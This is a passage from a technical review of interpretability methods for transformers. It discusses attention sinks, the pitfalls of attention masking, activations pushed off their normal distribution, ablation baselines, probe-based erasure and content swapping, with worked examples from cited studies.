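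Suppose a head gives weight 0.6 to a sink with a value of 0, 0.3 to a name with a value of 10, and 0.1 to another token with a value of 2. Its output is 3.2. If we mask the name, most of the freed weight goes to the sink and the output falls to about 0.3, close to the 0.2 that would remain if we deleted only the name's contribution. If we mask the sink instead, the output rises to 8, although the sink had contributed nothing. The earlier head whose remaining weights grew fiftyfold is an extreme case of this effect.

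Masking therefore disrupts the model less when the sink stays visible, and can disrupt it severely when the mask covers the sink. Masks described as covering "the prompt" or "all the text" usually include the first token, so it is worth repeating the masking with that token left visible, as Geva and colleagues did.

### Removing a sink

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, built a toy task in which a sink's only purpose is to let the model do nothing. The inputs were random vectors. The correct output was the input vector itself at some positions, where attention had to add nothing, and zero at the others, where attention had to cancel the vector. The trained model used token 0 as a sink. Positions where attention had to add nothing gave it 99.3% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.2%. Token 0's value vector was about 125 times shorter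 than an ordinary one.

| Intervention on the sink | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 |
| Replace its value with an ordinary token's | 0.500 |
| Mask it and rescale the other weights | 0.144 |

Masking the sink, token 0, made the error almost eight times as large, although zeroing the sink's value vector shows that it held nothing the model needed. The model needed the attention edge to it as a place to put attention. An experimenter who ran only the mask could have concluded that token 0 stored something important.

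Some attention sinks hold information that the model uses. In another task, Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. That token also drew more than 90% of the attention in both layers, but setting its value to zero in the second layer raised the error from 0.05 to 3.07. Attention maps look much the same whether or not the sink holds information that the model uses.

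Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers. Zeroing the value of an empty sink changed the model's final states very little, but removing attention to it changed them substantially. For sinks with larger values, both interventions affected the final states. Even for these sinks, substituting the sink's value from another image had much less effect than substituting an ordinary token's value, so most of what they contributed was the same for every image.

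*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that sinks are required for some tasks in which a model has to act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. In such a model the sink is part of the mechanism, so reweighting attention after training risks breaking it. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that masking a single sink severely degraded Llama-3.1-8B, which generates one token after another. Three diffusion language models, which generate many tokens in parallel, largely kept their performance with one, five or ten sinks masked. Left-to-right generation doesn't always predict harm from masking in systems built on language models, though, since the robot policy π0.5 did no worse when Zheng and colleagues masked its beginning-of-sequence token.

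### Image generators that tolerate the loss

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) removed sinks from Stable Diffusion 3, which turns random noise into an image over many steps, guided by a text prompt. At each step, they masked the key that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer. They generated images for 553 prompts with and without the mask, starting from the same noise.

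An automatic score for how well an image matches its prompt changed by −0.0005, with a 95% interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007. Wu and Summa had set 0.002 as the smallest change that would matter. A separate score, which predicts human preferences, didn't change significantly either. When they masked five keys per head, the preference score fell by 0.002 and the match with the prompt rose slightly. Masking 10 or 50 keys lowered the preference score significantly more than masking random keys did, but the match with the prompt stayed the same.

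The images themselves did change. Masking the top key in all heads of that layer changed them by 0.347 on a scale of perceptual difference, while masking a random key changed them by 0.053. Wu and Summa conclude that this roughly sixfold difference is specific to sinks. However, their random masks matched the top-key masks only in the number of keys, and a random key in a sequence of more than 4,000 tokens usually has a tiny weight. The larger change may therefore come from how much attention the mask redistributed, rather than from anything specific to sinks.

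The results from the toy task and the image generator differ partly because their sinks differ in strength. In the toy task, masking a key with 99.3% of the attention multiplies the remaining weights by about 140. In the image generator, the strongest key in the masked layer held about 9.5% on average, so masking it multiplies the others by only about 1.1. The measures also differ. A score for matching the prompt can stay constant while the picture changes, whereas the error in the toy task reflects any change in the output. It helps to record how much attention a sink holds in each head before masking it, because keys with 10% of the attention and keys with 99% are both called sinks.

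### A mask that keeps the sink visible

*How Language Models Process Negation* uses a mask designed to avoid this problem. At the chosen layers, the last position can attend only to itself and to the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. This blocks information from all other positions but leaves each head its usual place to put unused attention. In six language models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, these two tokens received 64 to 80% of the last position's attention before masking, averaged over layers, heads and prompts.

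In code, this is ordinary attention masking applied to every key except two. The paper acknowledges this and says the difference is the motivation, which is to remove what attention brings in while keeping the model in a reasonably normal state. Many heads attend mostly to the first token when they are inactive, so a head forced to attend there should behave much like an inactive one.

The averages can hide heads that masking disturbs much more. If a head normally puts 5% of its attention on the two visible tokens, masking makes it put all of it there, which multiplies their weights by 20. This is most likely to happen to heads that are collecting information from other tokens. If the current token has a long value vector, such a head will write a large copy of it into the residual stream. The mask also hides everything between the first and last tokens, so it can show that the last position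 needs to read something at these layers, but not which word.

To test one word, an experimenter can mask that word and move its attention weight to the sink, leaving all other weights unchanged. If the sink's value is close to zero, the result is nearly the same as deleting the word's contribution. The experimenter must first find the sink in each head, and the method fails in heads where the sink's value is large.

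### States that ordinary inputs never produce

Disrupting attention sinks is only one way to push a model into an off-distribution state. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem more generally, in interventions that overwrite part of a model's activations.

Their simplest argument is geometric. Suppose a model's normal states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre. One state lies at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and another at $(0, r)$, both on the edge. If we copy the first coordinate from one into the other, we get $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

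$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

The combination lies outside the disc, even though both original states were normal and so was each coordinate. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this for every possible swap. States can fill such a box if their coordinates vary independently, but the many dependencies among a model's activations generally prevent this.

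They then measured the effect for three common methods. One adds the average difference between two classes to a state. Another replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in activation space encode a variable and swaps the values along them between two inputs. They compared states using the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the normal ones than normal states were from each other.

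Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. A divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the rest of the model's computation. For example, if the next step multiplies a state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, however long $v$ is. A divergence can also be harmless when the intervention changes the size of a variable but later layers use only its sign.

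Pushing a network into an abnormal internal state becomes harmful, or "pernicious" in one paper's terms, when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. The paper gives a small example with three units, whose outputs sum to a score that is positive for class A and zero for class B. One unit computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs 0 if the result is negative. It outputs 0 for every normal state of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B states gives $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0, so the score is positive and the network classifies the state as A. The experimenter would see the predicted switch from B to A, but it would come entirely from a unit that is inactive when the network normally recognises A.

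The damage can also go unnoticed. Grant and colleagues added a third class and an input representing context to the example. The same altered state then gave the expected answer in some contexts and the third class in others. They call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out completely would require testing every context.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Activity in an unused direction doesn't undermine a claim about the model's output, but it can invalidate a claim about what a particular layer computes. Grant and colleagues have no general way to distinguish harmful from harmless divergence. They reduced divergence in DAS by adding a training penalty for departures from normal states, but this method can't be applied to an ordinary attention mask because it has no parameters to train.

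### The planted-pathway benchmark

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into real language models to find out whether any measurement separates harmful from harmless cases. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with tasks such as choosing "are" or "is" after "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

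Each set-up added 24 units with thresholds just above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the units were inactive on every prompt and the models' answers stayed the same. An intervention could activate the units by pushing a later state past a threshold. Liu and Chen could rerun every intervention with the units' pathways disabled, so they knew which interventions had relied on those pathways. They called an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the expected answer but the answer flipped when the pathways were disabled. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in total.

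The obvious warning sign, an altered state's distance from normal ones, was a poor guide to wrong-mechanism successes in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing. Two distance measures, one based on the nearest normal state and one on the local shape of normal states, scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway were therefore often closer to normal than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while altering it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change.

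For their alternative test, they recorded the range of values each neuron after the altered layer took in normal runs that gave the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while holding each neuron within its range, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. A large loss means the decision relied on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges.

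It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, as in the disc example. Scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activity onto nearby normal states before applying the limits raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for the verb task in Qwen. On the pronoun task, the score was still only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

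Planted pathways can't show how often natural ones cause problems. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is reassuring only about pathways that depend on out-of-range neurons, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used abnormal combinations of normal values.

### From patches to masks

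The papers by Grant and colleagues and by Liu and Chen tested patching and related methods but not attention masks, so applying their results to masking is an inference. There is reason to expect less trouble from masking, because after a mask a head still outputs a weighted average of real value vectors, and experimenters don't usually train a mask to produce a particular answer. Training was a major source of false successes in the benchmark. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on a model altered to include a pathway that could drive individual neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of its successes came mainly through that pathway.

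The output of a masked head is combined with a residual stream and other heads' outputs that it may never normally occur with, like the two coordinates in the disc example. Searching many heads and layers for the mask that causes the largest drop in performance is also a form of optimisation, and will favour masks that happen to disturb the model.

Masks also produce a different type of error: a patch through a hidden pathway produces the expected answer for the wrong reason, while a mask more often makes the model fail. A failure from any cause fits the hypothesis that the model needs the representation. Judging a mask by how far it moves the head's output would be unwise, because distance was a poor measure for patches and predicted the robot's movements poorly in π0.5.

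Liu and Chen's test doesn't transfer directly to masks. It covers only feed-forward neurons at the last position, so it would miss a disturbance that spreads through later attention or other positions.

### Choosing a better replacement

One alternative is to leave the edge open and replace the value it carries. The attention weights at that layer then stay normal, but the experimenter has to choose which value to insert. Li and Janson compared several choices on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

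The paper's own method, optimal ablation, inserts the constant that does the least damage on average. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so this deletes as much as inserting zero or the mean. No value chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because the average damage over several constants is never below the damage from the best one. Any extra loss from another such method therefore comes from spoofing. The table shows the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each method, for the median component.

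| Value inserted | Optimal loss as a share of this method's | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | No computation, but the component may never be near zero |
| Mean over inputs | 33.0% | A run over the data, and no real input may produce the mean |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% | Repeated draws, and the model may act on the other input's content |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | Hand-built pairs of prompts, which some tasks don't allow |
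| Best constant | 100% | A separate optimisation for each component and task |

For a component with the median ratio, if the best constant raised the loss by 0.1, zeroing would raise it by 0.9. Nearly all of the component's apparent importance would then come from using zero as the replacement. Replacements from matched prompts, which contained different names, gave results close to those of the best constant. These replacements can leave some useful information in place because they still depend on the original prompt.

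Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, since any constant may still convey misleading information to later layers. The constant can also fall outside the component's normal range. Liu and Chen's results raise the possibility that the optimisation will find a value that keeps the loss low through a hidden pathway, making a needed component look dispensable. Fitting the constant on one set of prompts and testing it on another guards against overfitting, but doesn't prevent this problem.

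For attention, the experimenter would apply these replacements to the value vectors at the masked positions.

### Masks of graded strength

Another option is to weaken an edge in steps. Wu and Summa added $\log \eta$ to the score of a sink, with $\eta$ running from 1 (no change) to 0 (a full mask). If the key had a weight of $a$, its new weight is

$$a' = \frac{\eta\, a}{1 - (1-\eta)\,a}$$

If the margin shrinks steadily as the attention weight falls, the result is consistent with the gradual removal of useful information. If the margin holds until the weight is nearly zero and then collapses, the increase in the other weights becomes a more likely cause. The margin shows this difference better than accuracy does. Wu and Summa's curves for the match between image and prompt stayed flat as the weight fell to zero.

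The steps in $\eta$ have to suit the key's attention weight. With $\eta = 0.5$, a key with a weight of 0.3 falls to 0.18, but a sink with 0.98 falls only to 0.96. Even at $\eta = 0.01$, the sink keeps a weight of 0.33. A sweep in equal steps would therefore leave a strong sink almost untouched until the last step, and the spacing itself would produce a sudden collapse. Steps by factors of ten avoid this. Each step requires another run over the data, and a partial mask tests sensitivity, so the claim of necessity still rests on the full mask.

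An experimenter can also apply a mask to only some of a model's layers. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) describes masking image tokens in only the first half of a vision model's layers. Masking more layers distorted the output and made performance fall too steeply, while masking fewer had too little effect to measure. The drawback is that later layers can still attend to the tokens.

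### What survives, and what the model answers instead

A mask that removes one piece of information should leave other abilities intact. In the negation study, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer on 50.5% of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Applying the sink-preserving mask from layer 17 to the end raised this to 67.8%. With the mask starting at that layer, accuracy on the same prompts without the negation was close to its normal 95.2%. General damage to the model would be unlikely to improve accuracy on the negated prompts while leaving the others nearly unaffected.

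This check requires a second task that the mask could have harmed, and that task must meet the requirements already described for matched controls. Success on the second task is evidence only about the contexts tested, so the mask could still have caused a change that doesn't show up in them. The two tasks should also be about equally hard, since a disturbance may ruin performance on a hard task without affecting an easy one.

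Wrong answers can help show whether a mask removed its target or merely confused the model. If the model loses the word "not" in the amphibian prompt, it should answer "frog" where it had answered "dog". If it is merely confused, both words should become less likely and the margin between them should shrink towards zero. A rise in the probability of "frog" is better evidence that the model lost "not" than a fall in the probability of "dog", so an experimenter should record the log-probabilities of both. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking a few layers around layer 14 sharply increased the number of prompts on which the model preferred the "frog" type of answer. The experimenters held the attention weights in all other layers at their recorded values so that later layers could not attend elsewhere in response to the mask.

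Even this result needs a control, because a damaged model may give the rival answer by default. These models already have a shortcut that favours "frog", so a disturbance could strengthen it without removing "not". Results from other layers are evidence against that explanation here. The same mask raised accuracy around layer 17 and made little difference in much later layers, so it does not cause the switch to "frog" at every layer.

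Reading the rival answer requires no extra runs, but the experimenter must be able to name the rival in advance for each prompt. It is of little use for yes-or-no questions, where the only wrong answer is the rival. There, the experimenter can compare prompts whose correct answer is "yes" with those whose correct answer is "no". However, a model may give the same answer to both sets either because it has lost the information or because the mask has otherwise damaged it.

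## Showing that the masked connection carries the representation

Suppose masking the edges from the last position to "Oslo" lowers accuracy on the northern-city task to chance, and matched controls rule out general damage. Then the model needs something it reads at "Oslo", but that may not be the latitude. Five further steps help show what the edges carry.

1. Probe the state at "Oslo" that the masked layers read. If no probe can find the latitude there, the edge probably doesn't carry it.
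2. Probe the last position after the masked layers, with and without the mask. The latitude should be easy to read in the intact run and harder to read in the masked one.
3. Leave the edge open and erase only the direction that encodes latitude at "Oslo".
4. Leave the edge open and swap in the content of a city with a different latitude.
5. Mask the edge, then restore the missing state at the last position from the intact run.

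### Transformers that balance brackets

Sharma and colleagues took most of these steps on models small enough to check each step. The models predict the next token in strings of brackets, where every closing bracket must match the type of the last bracket still open. After "( [ ]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")". The main model has two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with one head each and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Its strings use 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

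Probes were trained to predict three variables from the final state: the depth (how many brackets are open), the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms, and the type of the last open bracket. The probe for the last open bracket was always right, even on strings longer or deeper than those in training. Depth was harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on ordinary strings and 0.18 on longer ones. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35 on ordinary strings.

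Sharma and colleagues then masked edges in layer 1 and, separately, projected the probes' directions out of the residual stream. They measured accuracy mainly on closing brackets far from their opening brackets.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mask the edge to the last open bracket | −0.967 |
| Mask a random edge | −0.014 |
| Erase the depth directions | None |
| Erase 8 distance directions | −0.015 |
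| Erase 8 random directions | −0.485 |

For the patching test, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket and kept the cases where the model then closed it wrongly. They copied states from the original run into the altered one at the position that predicts the closing bracket. Copying states from before layer 1's attention recovered none of the original answers, while copying states from after it recovered all of them. They concluded that the model needs the edge to the last open bracket, whereas depth and distance are decodable but not causally necessary.

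They repeated the study on English sentences built from a template. Each sentence had one subject, up to three distracting nouns and a marker where the verb belongs, and the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. Accuracy was over 99% in all four training runs. In three of them, masking the layer-1 edge from the marker to the subject lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to roughly chance. In the fourth, some information about the subject also passed through layer 0, and accuracy fell sharply only when the mask covered both layers. The template left out other clues to the subject's number, such as "these" before a plural noun, so a single edge is more likely to be necessary here than in ordinary text.

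### What the mask and the patches establish

The code of a masking study is worth checking, because setting an attention score to zero does not block the edge. Sharma and colleagues set an entry in a boolean mask to True, which replaces the score with minus infinity before the softmax. A score of zero has no such effect, because adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. Suppose one key has 98% of the attention and 50 others share the rest equally. If the others have scores of 0, this key's score is about 7.8, and setting it to 0 lowers its weight to 2%. Subtracting 7.8 from every score would give the same original weights, but this key's score would then already be about 0, so setting it to 0 would change almost nothing.

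In PyTorch, a widely used software library, one attention function blocks edges marked True in the mask and another permits them, so a mask can be inverted by mistake. If that had happened here, the mask would have permitted the edge to the last open bracket and blocked the rest. The model could still have read that bracket, and accuracy would probably have stayed high. The large drop suggests that the mask blocked the intended edge.

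The random edge is a weak control because it carries at most about 2% of the attention. Accuracy after masking is better evidence, and the table gives it for four more models that Sharma and colleagues trained on harder versions of the task.

| Types of bracket | Maximum depth | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, masked | Guessing among the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
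| 30 | 14 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

Accuracy fell almost exactly to chance. This is the expected result if the mask removed only the information about the bracket's type, but a model that had broken down in some other way might also perform at chance.

The design of the patching experiment fixed most of its result in advance. The two strings differ only in the opening bracket, so the states at the predicting position are identical before layer 0, and copying one over the other changes nothing. No step after layer 1's attention moves information between positions, so copying in the original state there must restore the original answer, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The measurements taken after layer 0's attention and feed-forward blocks are the informative ones. Recovery was still zero at those points, so layer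 0 had not brought the bracket's type to this position in a form the model could use.

The patches covered the closing bracket and three positions on either side, so they missed any opening bracket more than three positions away. Patching the state at the opening bracket after layer 0 would be a useful addition, because the layer-1 edge reads that state.

These models have only two layers with one head each, so they also have little room for the backup heads and relay positions that can hide a mask's effect in larger models. The model from one additional training run found the matching bracket with layer 0 instead of layer 1, so masking only layer 1 could have missed the mechanism.

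### The case against depth

The claim that the models don't use depth is less well supported. The type of the next closing bracket depends only on the most recent unclosed bracket, so accuracy on closing brackets is a poor measure of whether a model uses depth. Other predictions depend directly on depth, because a string can end only at depth zero and the next token at the maximum depth must be a closing bracket. The probabilities of the end token and of opening brackets at these points would be a better test.

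Depth could also help the model find the last open bracket, the most recent one opened at the current depth, but only if the state that layer 1 reads contains depth. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the state after layer 1, where erasing a direction is too late to change where the head attends. In an appendix, they instead removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys. The share of attention on the last open bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 directions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They take this as evidence that the directions help determine where attention goes. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the variables are not necessary.

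The appendix result has a weakness too, because removing the probe's directions after the multiplication by $W_Q$ can delete information unrelated to depth or distance. Let a state be $h = u + v$, where $u$ is the part along the probe's directions. Erasing $u$ from the residual stream leaves the query $W_Q v$. Removing the same directions after the multiplication also removes any part of $W_Q v$ that lies along them. Removing the same number of random directions from the queries and keys would show how much of the effect is specific to the probe's directions.

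In the residual stream, removing random directions did far more damage than removing the probe's directions. The distance probe may have picked directions along which the states hardly vary, so removing them would change little, whatever they encode. Sharma and colleagues also removed 64 directions of each kind, which lowered accuracy by 0.931 for the distance directions and 0.959 for the random ones. Both removals delete the entire residual stream, which has only 64 dimensions, so the gap must have some other cause than the choice of directions, though Sharma and colleagues count it as further evidence against the use of distance.

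The clearest sign that these erasures are incomplete is that erasing the direction a probe had found for the last open bracket's type did much less damage than the mask. The output layer's only input is the residual stream, so if the model still predicts the right closing bracket, the type must still be in the residual stream. Sharma and colleagues infer instead that the model uses this information in the attention pattern rather than in the residual stream.

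### Checking that an erasure worked

A probe's direction is only one way to read a variable. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a state stores a variable $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe recovers $y$ perfectly. The model's performance collapses if the model reads the erased copy and doesn't change if it reads the other one. Since $y$ is still in the state either way, neither result shows whether the model needs it.

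Jiang tested this on small transformers and other sequence models. The usual erasure removes the component of a state $h$ along the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length one:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

A new probe trained on the altered states came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then repeated the cycle of probing and erasing until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. In two tasks, tracking the parity of a string of bits and the product of a series of permutations, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was erased. After the repeated erasure, the transformers lost about 95% of their accuracy above chance. They lost less than 4% when the same number of random directions was removed.

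Jiang's models also processed brackets. Removing 32 depth directions from a transformer eliminated 83% of its accuracy above chance, while removing random directions eliminated 4%. This shows that a variable can matter a great deal even when erasing a few directions suggests otherwise. It does not show that Sharma and colleagues' models need depth to predict the next bracket, because Jiang had trained this model to report the depth.

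The new probe takes little compute, and every erasure experiment should include one. Jiang also compares how strongly the states project onto the probe's direction and onto random directions, and disregards a one-direction result if the ratio is below three. Together, these checks make a negative result informative. In one run of a Mamba model on parity, erasing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the model performed as well as before. This is good evidence that the model did not need a linear encoding of parity at that layer, though it could still have used a non-linear one.

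Erasing many directions creates the opposite problem, because the drop in accuracy may come from losing other information those directions carried. In the bracket task, Jiang's transformer lost 59% of its accuracy above chance when 100 random directions were removed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, report that the repeated method removes the target but also alters states at random. They recommend two more precise alternatives. Mean projection removes the direction between the average states of the classes, and LEACE hides the variable from every linear probe while changing the states as little as possible.

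*Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced the practice of erasing a property and observing the model's behaviour, uses an older control for the same problem. It supplies the erased property again as an extra input and retrains the later layers. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. But the retrained layers may have learned a new way to do the task, so this is weaker evidence about the original model.

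Erasing depth can reduce accuracy, as expected, when a task requires it. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer models on interleaved strings of brackets, where the model has to count each type separately to know which brackets may close. Erasing one depth direction reduced the share of strings predicted without an error to almost zero, while erasing random directions had no effect. This measure exaggerates the damage, since a model that gets 95% of tokens right will complete only about 8% of 50-token strings without an error. Singh erased the direction just before the output layer, so the result doesn't show whether attention uses depth.

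### Reading the damage with frozen probes

A researcher can also measure a mask's effect on the representation directly, without relying on the model's answers. To do this, they train a probe on the intact model, freeze the probe, and apply it to the states of the masked run.

*From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) used attention masking to study how vision-language models recognise the parts of an image. Their main model divides an image into 576 patches, each with its own token position. At every layer, a linear probe assigned each patch to one of 150 classes, such as sky, ceiling or wall. The probes' maps of the image improved over the early layers of the language model and levelled off in the middle to late ones. Wu and colleagues suspected that patches correct one another through attention.

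To test this, they selected images in which the first probe confused two classes, for example by labelling parts of a ceiling as sky. In one run, they masked attention from all image positions to the patches labelled "sky" at every layer. In another, they did the same for the patches labelled "ceiling". At each layer, they counted the patches still wrongly labelled as sky, as a share of the initial number. This share fell faster than in the intact model when the "sky" patches were masked and more slowly when the "ceiling" patches were masked, in which case the errors could exceed the initial number. The same happened in images with other wrong labels, such as grass.

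The two masks had opposite effects, so general damage cannot explain both. But the two groups of patches may differ in size and in how much attention they receive. The count also falls when a patch changes from sky to another wrong class. Adding a mask on an unrelated class of similar size and counting correct labels would make the result more convincing.

A frozen probe may fail because the mask removed the information or because it changed the states into a form that the probe cannot read. Training a second probe on the masked states distinguishes these cases. If the second probe succeeds, the information is still present. The frozen probe remains useful even then, because the model's later layers are also frozen and may depend on the usual form.

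In the city example, the frozen probe would read Oslo's latitude at the last position, just after the masked layers. If masking the edge makes the latitude unreadable but doesn't change the probe's accuracy for some other property, the edge probably carries latitude. This wouldn't show whether the model uses the latitude. Wu and colleagues also scored the probes' labels rather than the model's written answers, so their experiment shows how attention maintains a representation, but not whether the answers depend on it.

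### Swapping content on an open edge

Replacing a variable with a different value avoids some of the difficulties of erasing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches in BERT on agreement between subject and verb. They used separately trained probes to measure completeness $C$, how fully an intervention changed the target, and selectivity $S$, how far it spared another property. They combined the two as

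$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 would score 0.64. At every layer, methods that erased the subject's grammatical number were much less reliable than methods that switched it between singular and plural.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied the idea to an attention edge. They trained ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The position $D$ of the digit counts from 0 at the right, so the answer is

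$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

In base 10, with $N = 255$ and $D = 1$, the model would divide 255 by 10, round down to 25, then divide 25 by 10 and take the remainder, 5. The models answered 99.83% of new questions correctly. At the token for $D$, a probe recovered the quotient $N/B^D$, explaining 96% of its variance. When Darade and Thorat stopped the answer positions from attending to this token at all layers, accuracy fell to 32%.

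Darade and Thorat tested whether the answer positions read the quotient from the token for $D$. They left the edge open and replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read at that token with those from another question. This changed only what the answer positions received, not the state at the token itself. The other question differed in just one of the three inputs and always had a different answer.

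| Input that differed | Kept the original answer | Gave the other question's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

If the answer depended on a quotient carried by this edge, a quotient from a question with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed at least some answers. Only a different $D$ changed any, so the answer positions use this edge to learn which digit to report and get $N$ and $B$ by other routes. The models had the quotient at the token for $D$ and needed to read that token, but the quotient did not affect the answer through this edge.

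Swapping the content did not reduce accuracy at all. The model might have relied on the original values of $N$ and $B$, which remained available elsewhere in the prompt, whenever they conflicted with the swapped content. But if the model used both sources, a conflict between them would normally reduce accuracy. The change in the answer's log-probability would reveal an influence too small to reduce accuracy.

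For the same test on latitude, the replacement should differ in latitude and as little else as possible. Suppose the prompt names Milan and Marseille and asks whether the first or the second lies further north. The correct answer is "first". Replacing Milan's content with that of Palermo, an Italian city much further south, should change the answer to "second" if the edge carries latitude and leave it unchanged if it carries the country. Lyon, a French city at about the same latitude as Milan, is a suitable control. Asking for "first" or "second" is safer than asking for the city's name, because the swap may also change the name that the model copies.

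If a representation could plausibly contain several things, the best replacement is one for which each possibility predicts a different answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this with prompts that pair people with things they like. In the original prompt, Ann likes ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. The replacement comes from a prompt where Ann is second in the list and likes pie, and the question is about her. If the swapped state at the last position encodes "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". A copy of the finished answer would also produce "pie", so the researchers needed another experiment to distinguish a pointer from a copied answer.

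Swapping a value changes what the query position receives, while swapping a key can change whether it attends there at all. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, replaced only selected values in prompts about family trees. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 then still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but named Daisy, from another prompt, as Beth's mother. The model evidently uses different values to answer the two questions, even though one relationship answers both, so an effect measured on one question need not apply to its reverse.

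Swapping keys alone can fail because the queries no longer match them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports such a case in stories about what characters have seen. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the states changed the answer only when it was done at both ends of the connection.

### Restoring what the mask removed

The last step connects the representation to the mask's effect. Let $x_i$ be the state at the query position just after the masked layers in the intact run, and $\tilde{x}_i$ the state at the same place in the masked run. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions thought to encode latitude. The experimenter restores only the part of the difference that lies along them:

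$$x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + P\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

If the answers return, these directions are sufficient to make up for the masked edge. Restoring the same number of random directions is a necessary control. Another useful test is to restore everything except the latitude directions, by replacing $P$ with $I - P$. If that also brings back the answers, the model can produce them without the latitude directions.

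Restoring the whole state is less informative. If the query position is the last one and no attention follows, the model must return to its original answer, as in the bracket study. The patch then shows only that the experimenter copied the state correctly.

Restoring only a few directions can activate a hidden pathway of the kind described earlier. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine a part the rest of the model ignores with a part that is normally inactive. In one of its examples, patching a misleading direction in a feed-forward block reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block had no comparable effect (−8%), as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out.

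If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, there is reason to suspect an artefact. It doesn't prove one, because a direction that the earlier work considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole state. Patching only the component that later layers can read is a more specific check, and it removed the effect of the misleading directions.

### What each pattern of results allows

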